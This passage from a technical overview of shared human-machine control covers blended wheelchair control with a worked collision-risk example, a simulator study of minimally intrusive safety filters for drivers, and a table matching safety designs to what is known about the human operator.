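$$\beta(s)\,\sigma_h(s,a)+(1-\beta(s))\,\sigma_r(s,a),$$

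where $\beta(s)$ is the weight of the person's command. The synthesis program looks for a $\sigma_r$ with which the blended behaviour satisfies the specification.

Suppose a wheelchair user drives through a doorway without waiting half the time, and doing so carries a collision risk of 0.06. The limit is 0.02, so the chair may go without waiting at most one time in three. With equal weights, the program's own probability $q$ of going has to satisfy

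$$0.5\times0.5+0.5\,q\leq\tfrac13,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\leq\tfrac16.$$

The designer can guarantee less as the user gets more control. If the user's weight is 0.8, for example, her commands alone produce a risk of $0.8\times0.5\times0.06=0.024$, so no program can keep the risk within the limit.

In 2019, Cubuktepe and others used inverse reinforcement learning to model a person's commands, then chose a program whose behaviour, when blended with those commands, stays as close as possible to what the person wanted. They applied the method to wheelchair navigation and drone missions. The guarantee depends on the estimated probabilities, so a user who is more impatient than the model predicts can cause the wheelchair to exceed the guaranteed limit.

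A safety filter can protect a human driver without such a model, because it treats the driver like any other agent whose actions may be unsafe. But people may dislike being overruled. *Safety with Agency*, a 2025 paper by Donggeon David Oh, Justin Lidard and others, tested this with volunteers in a car-racing simulator. Its filter corrects the driver's commands smoothly and as little as possible, instead of intervening at the last moment. Compared with driving unaided, the filter improved safety and satisfaction without making drivers feel less in control. Compared with a conventional filter, it made them feel more in control and more comfortable.

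Li and colleagues, by contrast, consider it unsafe for a controller to override a driver, because the controller's model of the surroundings may be wrong. The case for a filter is strong on a racetrack, where the surroundings are well known and the driver is at the limit of their ability. It is weaker on a pavement, where the person may have seen a child that the sensors missed.

### Which design suits which situation?

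In the table, "promised" means a proof covers performance within the model, and "hoped for" means performance depends on learning, prediction or the person.

| What the designer knows about the person | State space | Performance | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable probabilities | Small | Promised, if the search runs long enough | Permissive strategy with a learner inside it |
| Reliable probabilities for the person's commands | Small | Promised | Blended control |
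| Everything the person can do, and rough probabilities | Small enough to solve as a game | Hoped for | Uppaal Stratego |
| Response time of a person who can take over | Small | Promised until the handover | Synthesised controller with an alert |
| Limits on movement, and fair predictions | A few continuous dimensions | Hoped for | Planner that anticipates its shield |
| No behavioural model, only safety rules for each input | Large, if the policy can be verified | Hoped for | Verified policy with a selective shield |
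| Nothing about the driver's intentions | Large | Up to the driver | Safety filter for a human driver |
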